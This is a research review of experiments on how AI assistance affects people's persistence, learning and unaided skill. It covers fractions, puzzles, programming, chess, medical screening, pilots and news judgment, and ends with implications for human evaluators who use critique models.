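*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online in the United States. The first two used fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". After 12 problems (11 in the second experiment), the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading practice questions for the SAT, an American college entrance test, with five questions before the assistant was removed and three after. Each experiment took about 15 minutes.

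The control groups worked through the same problems without AI. In the fraction experiments, participants in both groups saw the correct solution after giving a wrong answer. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

| Final three problems, no AI | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
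| Solved by the AI group | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved by the control group | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Effect on problems solved (Cohen's d) | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.42 |
| Skipped by the AI group | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped by the control group | 11% | 7% | 1% |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment.

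The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. As a result, the study kept 185 of 191 people in the AI group and only 120 of 163 in the control group. If the excluded people had stayed in and solved none of the final problems, the two groups would have scored almost the same, about 55% and 54%. That assumption is extreme, but most of the excluded people were weak at fractions, so excluding them must account for some of the gap.

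Liu and colleagues point out this flaw and fixed it in the second experiment by selecting people with a short, unaided pretest. They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions they had already seen, and removed the sidebar when they removed the assistant. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The smaller figure is more trustworthy for fractions, though the true effect could be close to zero (95% interval for d, −0.36 to −0.03).

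In each experiment, skipped problems accounted for about half of the loss in correct answers, and mistakes accounted for the other half. These participants faced no penalty for skipping, so evaluators whose work someone checks might give up less readily.

The control group may have done better because its members had just worked through a dozen similar problems, while many people in the AI group had copied answers, and not because the assistant damaged anyone's skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a proposal for testing what people retain from AI-assisted fact-checking, therefore recommends two comparison groups, one that practises without AI and one that spends the time on something unrelated. Suppose everyone can solve 60% of the problems at the start. An hour later, people who practised alone solve 70%, people who used an AI solve 64%, and people who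 watched a film still solve 60%. The AI users have improved, but by six points less than the people who practised alone. Liu and colleagues had no group like the film-watchers, so they can't tell missed practice from actual harm.

### Why choosing to ask for help muddies the comparison

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly wanted direct answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who wanted hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this difference doesn't establish that copying answers caused the lower score or that asking for hints is harmless.

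The remaining 12% are a good reason for doubt. They said they had not used the assistant at all, and the chat logs mostly confirm this, so, like the control group, they had solved the problems alone. Yet they solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group, and chance would rarely produce a gap that big. The assistant could not have taught them fractions if they ignored it, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined in the first place.

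The groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, which consisted of three easy problems. If the pretest missed a real difference between the people who refused help and everyone else, it could also have missed one between the people who wanted answers and everyone else. Someone who finds fractions tiresome may copy the answers and then give up on the final problems, even if copying has no effect. Random assignment solves this because it spreads tired, able and stubborn people roughly evenly across the groups.

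### Cheaper help in a logic puzzle

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) randomly varied how many points people lost for requesting help with a puzzle, since researchers can't easily force people to ask for help. The puzzle was to put six objects in order using five clues. The 124 participants solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with help available to some of them, and then alone again for about eight minutes. Each request revealed the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.18 points in one group and 0.1 in another.

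| | No help | Expensive help | Cheap help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42 | 39 | 43 |
| Average number of requests | – | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Gain in correct placements per minute, first phase to last | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in the last phase | 92 | 87 | 112 |

All three groups improved, so there is no sign of lost skill. People in the cheap-help group gained about two thirds as much as those without help, which suggests they learned more slowly.

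The evidence for this is modest. Wu and colleagues used lenient one-sided tests for the number of requests and the gain in speed. Under the more usual two-sided test, a difference in requests this large would occur by chance about one time in seven, and the difference in speed gains between the cheap-help and no-help groups about one time in five. The evidence on time is stronger: in the last phase, the cheap-help group took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the no-help group (p = 0.01), although accuracy was about the same in all three groups. Some objects carried markers linked to particular positions, and people who had bought the positions may have had less reason to notice the markers.

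Wu and colleagues put more weight on comparing people who had asked for help with those who never had. In the last phase, those who had asked placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, against 3.86 for those who had not. This is weaker evidence than the difference between the price groups, because people who struggle with the puzzles are more likely to ask for help and more likely to be slow later. The group that never asked is also mixed, since 42 of its 75 members had no help available and the other 33 chose to do without it.

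In a statistical model that accounts for starting ability, people who spent a larger share of their time working on their own before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no difference. This fits the common-sense view that help is less harmful after an honest attempt, but motivation could explain both the time spent working alone and the improvement.

Wu and colleagues used people's speed in the middle phase to predict their speed in the last one. The prediction was too high for people who had asked for help and too low for those who had not. Whatever caused the difference, a manager who judged people's unaided skill by their assisted results would make the same mistake.

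### Software engineers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) used a task closer to professional work. The 52 participants wrote Python code at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. Half had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write both programs in full. All participants could search the web, according to Scientific American. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

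The engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company behind the study. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the effect is fairly large (d = 0.74, p = 0.01). The assistant saved only about two minutes on average, which was not statistically significant. Although four of the 26 engineers without it ran out of time on the second program, their group still learned more.

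The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this analysis, so the result needs repeating. They suggest, plausibly, that the gap arose because the engineers without the assistant ran into more errors while they worked and had to fix them. If that is right, an assistant that prevents errors also removes practice in diagnosing them. Debugging questions test a skill close to error detection, but they usually reveal that there is a bug.

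This result reflects a skill that never formed rather than one that was lost, because nobody in the study knew Trio beforehand. Shen and Tamkin did not test whether 35 minutes with an assistant had changed the engineers' general ability to find bugs in Python. Such a change would have been very surprising, since more than half of them had been programming for at least seven years.

Results varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 assisted engineers into six groups.

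| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over the second program | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% |

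The four people who left the checking to the assistant did worst. That would be a bad sign for evaluators who rely on a critique model to find errors, but four people is a small sample. They also took the longest, so they may have kept asking for checks because they were confused.

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the 67% average of the group without AI. But they were the better-scoring half of the assisted group, and the better-scoring half of the other group must also have averaged more than 67%, so the comparison does not show that careful use does not harm learning. Researchers would have to assign people at random to ask for explanations to find out whether explanations protect learning.

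Participants in online experiments may use AI when they are supposed to work without it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the no-AI group did so, and in the second about 25% still did, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use AI on the final problems. If some ignored this, the measured gap could be too large or too small, depending on which group cheated more.

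*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand code they have just produced with AI. Fifty-four computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe, using either an agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent users got more of the task right but scored much lower on questions about their own programs (d above 0.8). They could review each edit and accept or reject it, but this was evidently not enough to make them understand the code.

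The students then added features without the agent. Former agent users did slightly better, probably because they were building on better programs, but their advantage reversed once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version. I would not rely on that reversal, because the agent had improved the first versions. A student who produced a poor one with the agent was probably weaker than a student who produced an equally poor one without it. The comprehension result is more reliable, but it concerns knowledge of one program. A reviewer needs such knowledge to find a fault in that program, but could lack it and still be good at reviewing code in general.

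### Longer use and delayed tests

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested somewhat longer exposure in school lessons. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, they gave nearly a thousand high-school students different kinds of access to GPT-4 in mathematics. The experiment ran for four 90-minute sessions at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost. Students with an ordinary chat interface earned grades 48% higher on practice problems than students without AI. When the researchers took the assistant away, the same students earned grades 17% lower than students who had never had it.

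A second version of the assistant, with instructions meant to protect learning, raised practice grades by 127% compared with students without AI and largely avoided the later harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of this research, notes that the lack of a later deficit suggests the design helped but doesn't establish it. I am more struck by how little the practice grades indicated about unaided performance, since there is no sign that students with the protective version did correspondingly better alone.

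The longest randomised experiment of this kind used chess. Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani gave 216 chess club members a 12-week online training course (Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*). Players who could ask an AI for help at will improved by 30%, while those who received help only when the system provided it improved by 64%, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The first group used the AI more as the weeks went by, even though they knew they were relying on it too much, INSEAD Knowledge reports.

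These players had trained for at least a year, so they had a skill to lose. They still improved, but more slowly. This tempers the more negative results, although training to improve is different from doing a job, and the experiment compared two kinds of help, so it cannot show how the players would have done with none.

Delayed tests have given conflicting results. Fan describes a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with a chatbot or by traditional means. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. In a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes (2026), access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains lasted among people who had asked the assistant for explanations but not among those who had asked it for text, though participants had again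 chosen what to ask for. Both trials tested newly learned material, so their results apply to skills that are not yet formed.

Some experiments find no lasting effect on skill. In a study cited by Trattner, Karny and colleagues found that people did better at a decision-making task with assistance, but showed neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit after it ended.

Researchers have had to give up randomisation to study exposure lasting years. Trattner describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The estimate assumes that early adopters would otherwise have progressed like late adopters, but students who are starting to struggle may well look for help sooner.

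### Judging news over four weeks

Participants in the experiments so far did not have to find errors in somebody else's work, apart from a few quiz questions about code. Two studies from the MIT Media Lab come closer. Participants looked at news headlines with images, some real and some generated by AI, and decided which were fake. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 80 people discussed the items with a chatbot, and their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90%. On new items without the chatbot, it fell back to 60%, so their unaided accuracy had neither improved nor declined.

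Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in the last session than in the first. The researchers conclude that AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run.

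The study's own data give good reason to doubt that participants were losing the ability to spot fake news. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, did not change significantly over the four weeks. If they had been losing the skill, that accuracy should have fallen too. The decline appeared only in the minutes after a conversation, when people may have been tired, bored or still expecting someone to correct them. Trattner also notes that no group went through the same four weeks without AI. People doing a repetitive task for the third time might get careless by the end, with or without a chatbot.

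If the same pattern holds in critique-assisted work, an evaluator who has just judged 20 answers with a critique model could be unusually poor at judging the next one alone, but back to normal the following morning.

### From fifteen minutes to a year at work

Liu and colleagues establish that taking an assistant away can leave people temporarily worse off than if they had never had it. This drop cannot be the decay of a long-held skill, because adults who learned fractions at school would not forget them during a quarter of an hour with GPT-5. The participants may have been less warmed up than the control group, or less willing to make an effort. The next section compares such explanations.

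That effect can't be multiplied by the length of a career to estimate the effect of long-term use. If people get used to instant answers, the effect could reach its full size in 15 minutes and wear off after a few unaided problems, and a year of use would add nothing. If the effect comes from missed practice, each day might add a little, and the total after a year could be large. A 15-minute experiment would find the same gap in both cases. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect grows with use or how long it lasts, and with only three final problems, they were unlikely to see it fade. An experiment could begin to distinguish these possibilities by giving some people a day of assistance and others a month, then testing both groups on the day of removal and again a week later.

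Professionals also differ from most of the people in these experiments. An expert who accepts an AI's answer has already done the task thousands of times, so one missed repetition matters less than it does for a student still learning the method. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists showed no significant decline when CADe was removed after months of use, and that result is more relevant to skilled evaluators than results from online volunteers solving fractions.

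The learning experiments also apply to professionals when the work is new to them. Shen and Tamkin's engineers were competent programmers, but those who had an AI assistant still learned less about Trio. Evaluators often face new work because they judge models on increasingly hard subjects. An evaluator with ten years of experience in Python could keep that skill and still never learn to find errors in the next language if a critique model finds them from the first day.

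## Lost skill, reduced effort or changed habits

People may do worse without an AI because they have lost ability through lack of practice, because they are trying less hard, or because they still search in a way that suited working with the AI. The difference matters because a reminder might quickly fix low effort, while someone who has lost knowledge has to learn it again. No study so far was designed to separate these explanations, but the cases differ enough to make some explanations more likely than others.

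| Case | Exposure | Skill already held? | AI still used on other days? | Unaided measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish endoscopists | About three months | Yes | Yes | Share of colonoscopies with an adenoma | Fell by 6 points, though the patients may have changed |
| Japanese endoscopists | Three years | Yes | Yes | Adenoma detection against a fixed standard | No decline |
| Experienced Norwegian endoscopists | About 181 assisted colonoscopies each | Yes | No | Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | No significant change |
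| Boeing 747 pilots | Most of a career | Yes | Yes | Hand flying, navigation and failed instruments | Good hand control, weak navigation and diagnosis |
| Long-haul pilots | Years | Yes | Yes | Precision of a manual approach | Less precise than short-haul pilots |
| Finnish accountants | About seven years | Some of them | No | No test, only errors in real accounts | Missed a required adjustment |
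| Adults solving fractions | About ten minutes | Mostly | No | Three problems | 6 points below the control group in the better experiment |
| Logic-puzzle players | 20 minutes | No | No | Correct placements per minute | Improved about a third less with cheap help than with none |
| Software engineers | Up to 35 minutes | Not with this library | No | Quiz | About 15 points below the control group |
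| People judging news | Three sessions in four weeks | Partly | Yes, at the next session | New items straight after a chatbot conversation | 15.3% lower by the last session |

Longer exposure did not reliably lead to worse results. The Japanese endoscopists showed no decline after three years, while the people solving fractions fell behind within minutes. The results for the puzzle players and the engineers don't help distinguish between the explanations, because both groups were learning something new and had no established skill or habit to lose.

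### What each explanation predicts

| | Lost skill | Reduced effort | Changed habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Usually over months, but sooner for newly learned material | Within minutes | Over days or weeks of regular use |
| After the AI has gone for good | Skill returns with practice | Performance returns as soon as the person tries | The habit fades over days or weeks of unaided work |
| Effect of a warning or a bonus | Small | Large and immediate | Helps if the person knows what to change, but may wear off |

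The timings for habits are rough, because none of these studies measured how quickly a way of searching forms or fades.

A quick recovery is also weaker evidence against lost skill than it seems. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes an early researcher, Swift, who practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. In studies of this kind, people did worse at first after the break but needed less time to relearn the skill than to learn it. An evaluator who recovers within a week may therefore have lost the skill and relearned it. The first few unaided items after the AI is removed are more informative, because practice has not yet had time to help.

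Giving people a warning or a bonus would be the best way to tell the explanations apart. If they return to their old level as soon as they are paid for each error they find, they had not lost the skill. No one tried this in any of the cases in the table.

### Decay through disuse

The best-known meta-analysis of skill decay, by Arthur and colleagues (1998), combined studies in which people learned a task, stopped doing it for a time and were then tested again. The table gives their results as reported by Tatel, with each change in standard deviations. A change of −1 means the average person scored about as well after the break as someone near the 16th percentile had scored before it.

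| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

(Elsewhere, Tatel's text puts the last figure at −1.40.)

Longer breaks went with larger losses overall, but the averages don't fall steadily. Some rows contain very few results, and the tasks varied between studies. More than half of the results came from breaks of a week or less.

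The loss also varied with the type of task. People lost 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. They lost 1.02 when researchers scored accuracy and 0.33 when they scored speed. These averages are discouraging for evaluators, because judging a proof or a program is cognitive work in which accuracy matters most. But the cognitive tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, which differs greatly from following an argument. People lost almost as much skill on tasks they would meet outside a laboratory (0.93) as on artificial ones (0.98).

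Tatel repeated the analysis using only studies of motor skills published by 1998. The loss of accuracy after a week or less was 0.13, compared with 1.01 in the original analysis. The loss after more than a year was 2.51, but that figure averages only seven results. This suggests that the rapid losses in the original analysis came largely from tasks that depend on remembering facts.

The later journal article, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combined 457 reports on skills with a motor component. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, and after about six and a half months people had lost half of what they had gained in training. At that monthly rate, someone who did no colonoscopies for three months would lose about a quarter of a standard deviation in accuracy.

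The Polish endoscopists should have lost much less than that, because they never stopped doing unaided colonoscopies. Their long experience should also have protected them. An older meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues, which Tatel cites, found that continuing to practise after becoming proficient moderately improves retention (d = 0.63). Decay is therefore a poor explanation for the Polish result. It fits the Japanese result better, since people who keep practising should keep their skill.

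The Norwegian trial provides little evidence about skill decay. Its experienced endoscopists may have largely ignored the software, in which case they never stopped practising. Any who did lose some skill then had months of unaided work to regain it.

The pilots' results fit the decay explanation fairly well. Few of them practised flying fully by hand and none had kept up radio navigation. They still controlled the aircraft well but struggled to keep track of where they were, as one would expect if cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) use this evidence to argue that AI assistants could cause more decay than autopilots do, because they take over more of the recognising and reasoning. The argument is reasonable but theoretical, since Macnamara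 and colleagues knew of no research at the time on how AI assistants affect their users' skill. They also describe major declines in the pilots' skills, which a single test without an earlier baseline cannot establish.

The Finnish accountants provide the strongest evidence of lost knowledge. They had stopped doing the calculations altogether, which is much closer to complete disuse than anything in the colonoscopy studies, and trying harder was not enough to bring the knowledge back. Some of them, though, had never fully developed the skill.

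### Less effort when help is expected

People may search less thoroughly if they know that software is also searching. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 21 people, 11 of them experienced. Seventeen videos contained a polyp, and in the other twelve the software marked only harmless tissue. Everyone watched all the videos twice, three weeks apart, once with the software's boxes and once without, and knew in advance which version they would see.

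With the software's boxes on, participants' eyes travelled about 7% less far across the screen, and about 11% less far in the videos without polyps. They also mistook normal tissue for a polyp more often, typically in six cases instead of four. The software usually marked polyps before participants reacted to them (after 1.2 seconds, compared with 3.0 for participants alone), but participants were no faster with its help.

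Troya and colleagues suggest that participants moved their eyes less because they were waiting for a box to appear. Participants may instead have been looking at the boxes already there. When a false box was on screen, they looked at it about 44% of the time, and while checking a box they were not scanning the rest of the picture.

Shorter eye travel doesn't necessarily mean worse searching, either. In *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, a further analysis of data from a randomised trial, endoscopists who moved their eyes slowly found more adenomas. Where people look may matter more than how far their eyes travel. Endoscopists who look more towards the edges of the screen tend to find more lesions, according to the review *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*. Troya's participants typically found 16 of the 17 polyps with or without the software, so the test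 could hardly have shown a harmful effect.

An experiment based on breast screening gives clearer evidence that expecting help changes how people search. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, asked 52 non-experts to look for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of cancer, in artificial images. Each person searched 100 images with software prompts and 100 without. The prompts appeared only after a first, unaided look. During that first look, people covered less of the image than when no prompts were coming. No prompts were on the screen yet to draw their eyes, so the expectation of help must have made the difference.

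Despite the shorter search, participants found the targets that the software failed to mark about as often in both conditions. They may have skipped areas where they were unlikely to find anything, or made up for the shorter search in their second look. The ten British breast-screening readers described earlier did much worse on cancers that the software missed, but researchers had chosen unusually many such cases.

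In these experiments, the AI was on or about to come on. An endoscopist who knows that the AI is off for the day has no reason to leave the searching to it. So if the Polish endoscopists did search less carefully on AI-free days, expecting help is not enough to explain it. They must have carried over habits from days with AI, or found unaided work more tiresome than before.

Something like reduced effort probably occurred in the fraction experiments. After the assistant was removed, participants skipped more problems than the control group, even though they could see that no more help was coming. Low motivation is the obvious explanation, though no one tested whether a bonus would have stopped the skipping.

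The results of the news study also fit a temporary drop in effort. People did worse just after talking to the chatbot but began the next session at their usual level. Lost skill would not have come back between sessions without practice, and a lasting habit should have affected the start of each session too.

### Warnings while the AI is on

Some researchers have tested warnings, but only on people still using the software. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) found that describing the software as fallible helped medically untrained participants find cancers in breast images. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, similar participants made worse decisions when told how accurate the software was. The wording of a warning may therefore matter a good deal.

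Training in AI's weaknesses doesn't reliably protect professionals from its errors. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians who had received such training were still misled by a model's wrong advice. The training may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. These results suggest that a person can know that a tool makes mistakes and still not change how they look for them. That could be a problem of effort or habit, so a failed warning would not prove that the skill has been lost.

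### Changed habits of search

In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov argue that endoscopists who use AI start looking for its markings instead of for polyps. They base this on Troya's eye-tracking study, which recorded people while the software was on, so it is indirect evidence that the habit continues when they work without AI.

Van de Sande and colleagues describe the change more favourably. They distinguish automation bias, in which people defer to a wrong suggestion in the moment, from skill reallocation, which develops over time. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. An endoscopist who no longer has to study every frame might spend more time exposing hidden areas of the bowel, telling dangerous growths from harmless ones and deciding what to do next. On this view, reallocation is harmful only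 if hospitals fail to preserve the skill that endoscopists need when the AI is absent, working poorly or misleading.

This usefully corrects the assumption that any decline in an unaided skill is a net loss. A clinic could reasonably accept slightly worse unaided detection for better treatment decisions. But van de Sande and colleagues go too far when they say the Polish study shows that reallocation is already happening. The study would have had to find that some other part of the endoscopists' work had improved. It did not measure how well they exposed the bowel or managed patients afterwards, and their detection rate with the AI on was no better than before the AI arrived.

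People also don't always use freed attention well. The Finnish accountants saved time, but they stopped following changes in tax law and examining the reports they sent out. Their firm clearly illustrates the harmful outcome that van de Sande and colleagues describe, because it kept almost none of the skill it would need without the program.

If the Polish decline was real, changed habits explain it better than lost skill does. The decline appeared within months, among experts who still used the AI on other days. The Norwegian result fits this explanation, since any such habit could have faded during the months without the software. The long-haul pilots' smoother flying style may be another example of a changed habit.

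The Japanese study is the main evidence against the habit explanation. Its endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI, and did so for much longer, but their unaided detection did not decline.

Habit and lost skill also partly overlap. According to Tatel, older reviews proposed that people forget a skill either because the memory weakens or because later learning interferes with recall. An endoscopist who has learned to respond to the AI's boxes may find it harder to return to the old search pattern despite still remembering it. In that case, some unaided practice might bring the skill back quickly, but a reminder alone might not.

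Researchers could test which of these explanations is right in a hospital that switches its AI off on certain days. At the start of each AI-free day, they could remind a random half of the endoscopists that the AI's boxes will not appear, and ask them to scan the edges of the screen. If the reminded group's detection rate returns to its old level at once, the cause was reduced effort or an easily corrected habit. If it rises only after several AI-free days in a row, a more stubborn habit or a real loss of skill would be more likely.

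### Do people notice their own decline?

Macnamara and colleagues argue that experts may not notice when AI weakens their skills. A surgeon who stops operating for a year knows that he or she is out of practice, but one who operates every week with an AI assistant may take successful operations as proof of undiminished skill, even if the assistant has been choosing the technique or pointing out the anatomy. An AI's explanations can also make learners feel that they understand more than they do.

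The accounting case matches this closely, because reports stayed correct while the program was running and neither the accountants nor their managers realised what the accountants could no longer do. The airline pilots who overrated their manual flying also fit, though nobody knows whether they had judged themselves more accurately earlier in their careers.

People often misjudge their own ability even without AI. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which at least 95% overestimated their performance. They also cite research in which people who relied more on AI became worse at detecting its errors but remained just as confident. That research concerns people's performance while using AI, so it is evidence of unnoticed overreliance rather than unnoticed deskilling.

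Some people do suspect that their skills have declined. The chess players in the 12-week experiment knew they were using the AI too much, and some knowledge workers told interviewers they had lost skills. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, a three-wave survey, found that participants became less confident that they could prove a solution correct for difficult and complex problems, although they stayed confident that the solutions were right. If they became less confident because they noticed they were getting worse at checking, this would count against Macnamara and colleagues.

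The survey is too weak to settle the matter. It had 21 participants in the first wave, 36 in the second and 23 in the third, all from one German campus, and some people left while others joined. The share of students rose from 43% to 61%, which could have lowered average confidence even if no individual's confidence had changed. The survey had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone's unaided ability had fallen.

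In the survey, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 47.8% across four problems of increasing difficulty, not over the six months. On the hardest problem, the share of people who believed their solution was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who were right. This gap does not necessarily show overconfidence, because the two percentages may describe partly different people. The questionnaire asked only those who had used ChatGPT whether they believed the solution, while anyone could submit an answer.

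To find out whether people notice a decline, researchers would have to test them without AI before they start using it and again a year later, and ask them to predict their score before each test. An evaluator who expected to find 70% of planted errors both times, but found 70% the first time and 60% the second, would have missed the decline.

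## What could happen to evaluators who work with critique models

No one appears to have tested whether evaluators become worse at finding errors unaided after prolonged use of critique models. The experiments on these models measure whether people judge better while they can see the critique, and most participants work for only a few hours. But some of the experiments also recorded how much people still search for errors themselves after a model has done so.

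### What the first critique experiments measured

Saunders and colleagues asked paid labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary of a longer text. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from a model and could add any of them to their list with a click. Assisted labelers listed about 50% more flaws. In deliberately misleading summaries, they found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labelers working alone.

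Most of the flaws on the assisted labelers' lists came from the model, and the labelers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they took from it. They took about as many critiques as the unassisted labelers wrote, and their lists were 50% longer in total, so they must have written only about half as many critiques themselves as the unassisted group did. They may have searched less, but the model had probably already listed some flaws they would have found anyway, and they had no reason to write those out again.

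McAleese and colleagues ran a similar test on code with CriticGPT, a critique model from the GPT-4 family that is far behind today's models. The reviewers were professional contractors who typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT alone caught many more planted bugs than they did. With its help, they wrote more complete reviews than they had alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They improved its reviews mainly by removing invented bugs and trivial complaints, which gave them more practice in weighing objections than in searching for bugs.

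### When the assistant is wrong

Later experiments focused more on the assistant's mistakes. In two studies, Recchia and colleagues told participants that a model was usually but not always right, and tested simple ways of helping them check its answers. The help gave no overall advantage, although seeing arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong. In the second study, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were incorrect.

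The form of help also matters. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance, using the 280 sentences that their AI fact-checker found hardest to judge. When the AI's verdict was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts were correct 86% of the time, against 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters (61.5%). Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence got most of the benefit without the harm, scoring 79.3% when the AI was right and 64.0% when it was wrong.

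Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. On sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unaided accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, so raters could have caught some of those errors by searching more carefully. But when both groups could earn the bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided raters, so the bonus did not stop them deferring to the AI.

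In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showing people the model's two leading answers helped mainly where the model was right. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, whose work they had to check. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but still passed the automatic checks, much as a critique model can fail to flag an error. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

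None of these experiments tested evaluators without help after weeks of assisted work. The closest evidence comes incidentally from Jain and colleagues, who recruited several waves of raters from the same pool. Many of those raters worked with the AI between waves, yet the pool got better at unaided fact-checking over time, so a few hours of assisted work did not ruin the pool's unaided skill. But the comparison doesn't follow individual raters, and the better ones may have been more likely to come back.

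By the last wave, the evidence that had helped earlier raters no longer made a significant difference. Help that included the AI's verdicts and confidence now made people less accurate than they were working alone. A poorly designed assistant may therefore reduce practised evaluators' accuracy more than beginners'.

### What could speed up or slow down the loss

Four features of an evaluator's job probably affect whether the skill lasts.

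The most obvious factor in skill loss is whether evaluators search an answer for errors before they read the critique. McAleese's contractors could see the model's comments from the start, so the procedure didn't require an independent search. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking people to record their own view before they see the AI's, which would give evaluators some unaided practice on every item. But evaluators might search less thoroughly if they know a critique is coming. In the breast-screening experiment, non-experts who knew that prompts would follow covered less of the image on their first look.

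Evaluators also need to find out when they were wrong. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had actually performed before starting the next three. They fixed 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Everyone received this feedback, so part of the gain may have come from practice or from guessing that the experiment contained traps. Still, the improvement is large for a single session and suggests that people can quickly learn to look for defects even when the tests pass.

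McAleese's contractors planted bugs in code, wrote an explanation of each one, checked that the critique model sometimes missed it, and then rated several critiques of the same code. They always knew where the planted bug was, whereas evaluators in ordinary work often don't know the true answer. Someone who regularly plants and checks bugs this way gets practice in seeing how errors escape notice and what the critique model tends to overlook, which ordinary reviewing may not provide.

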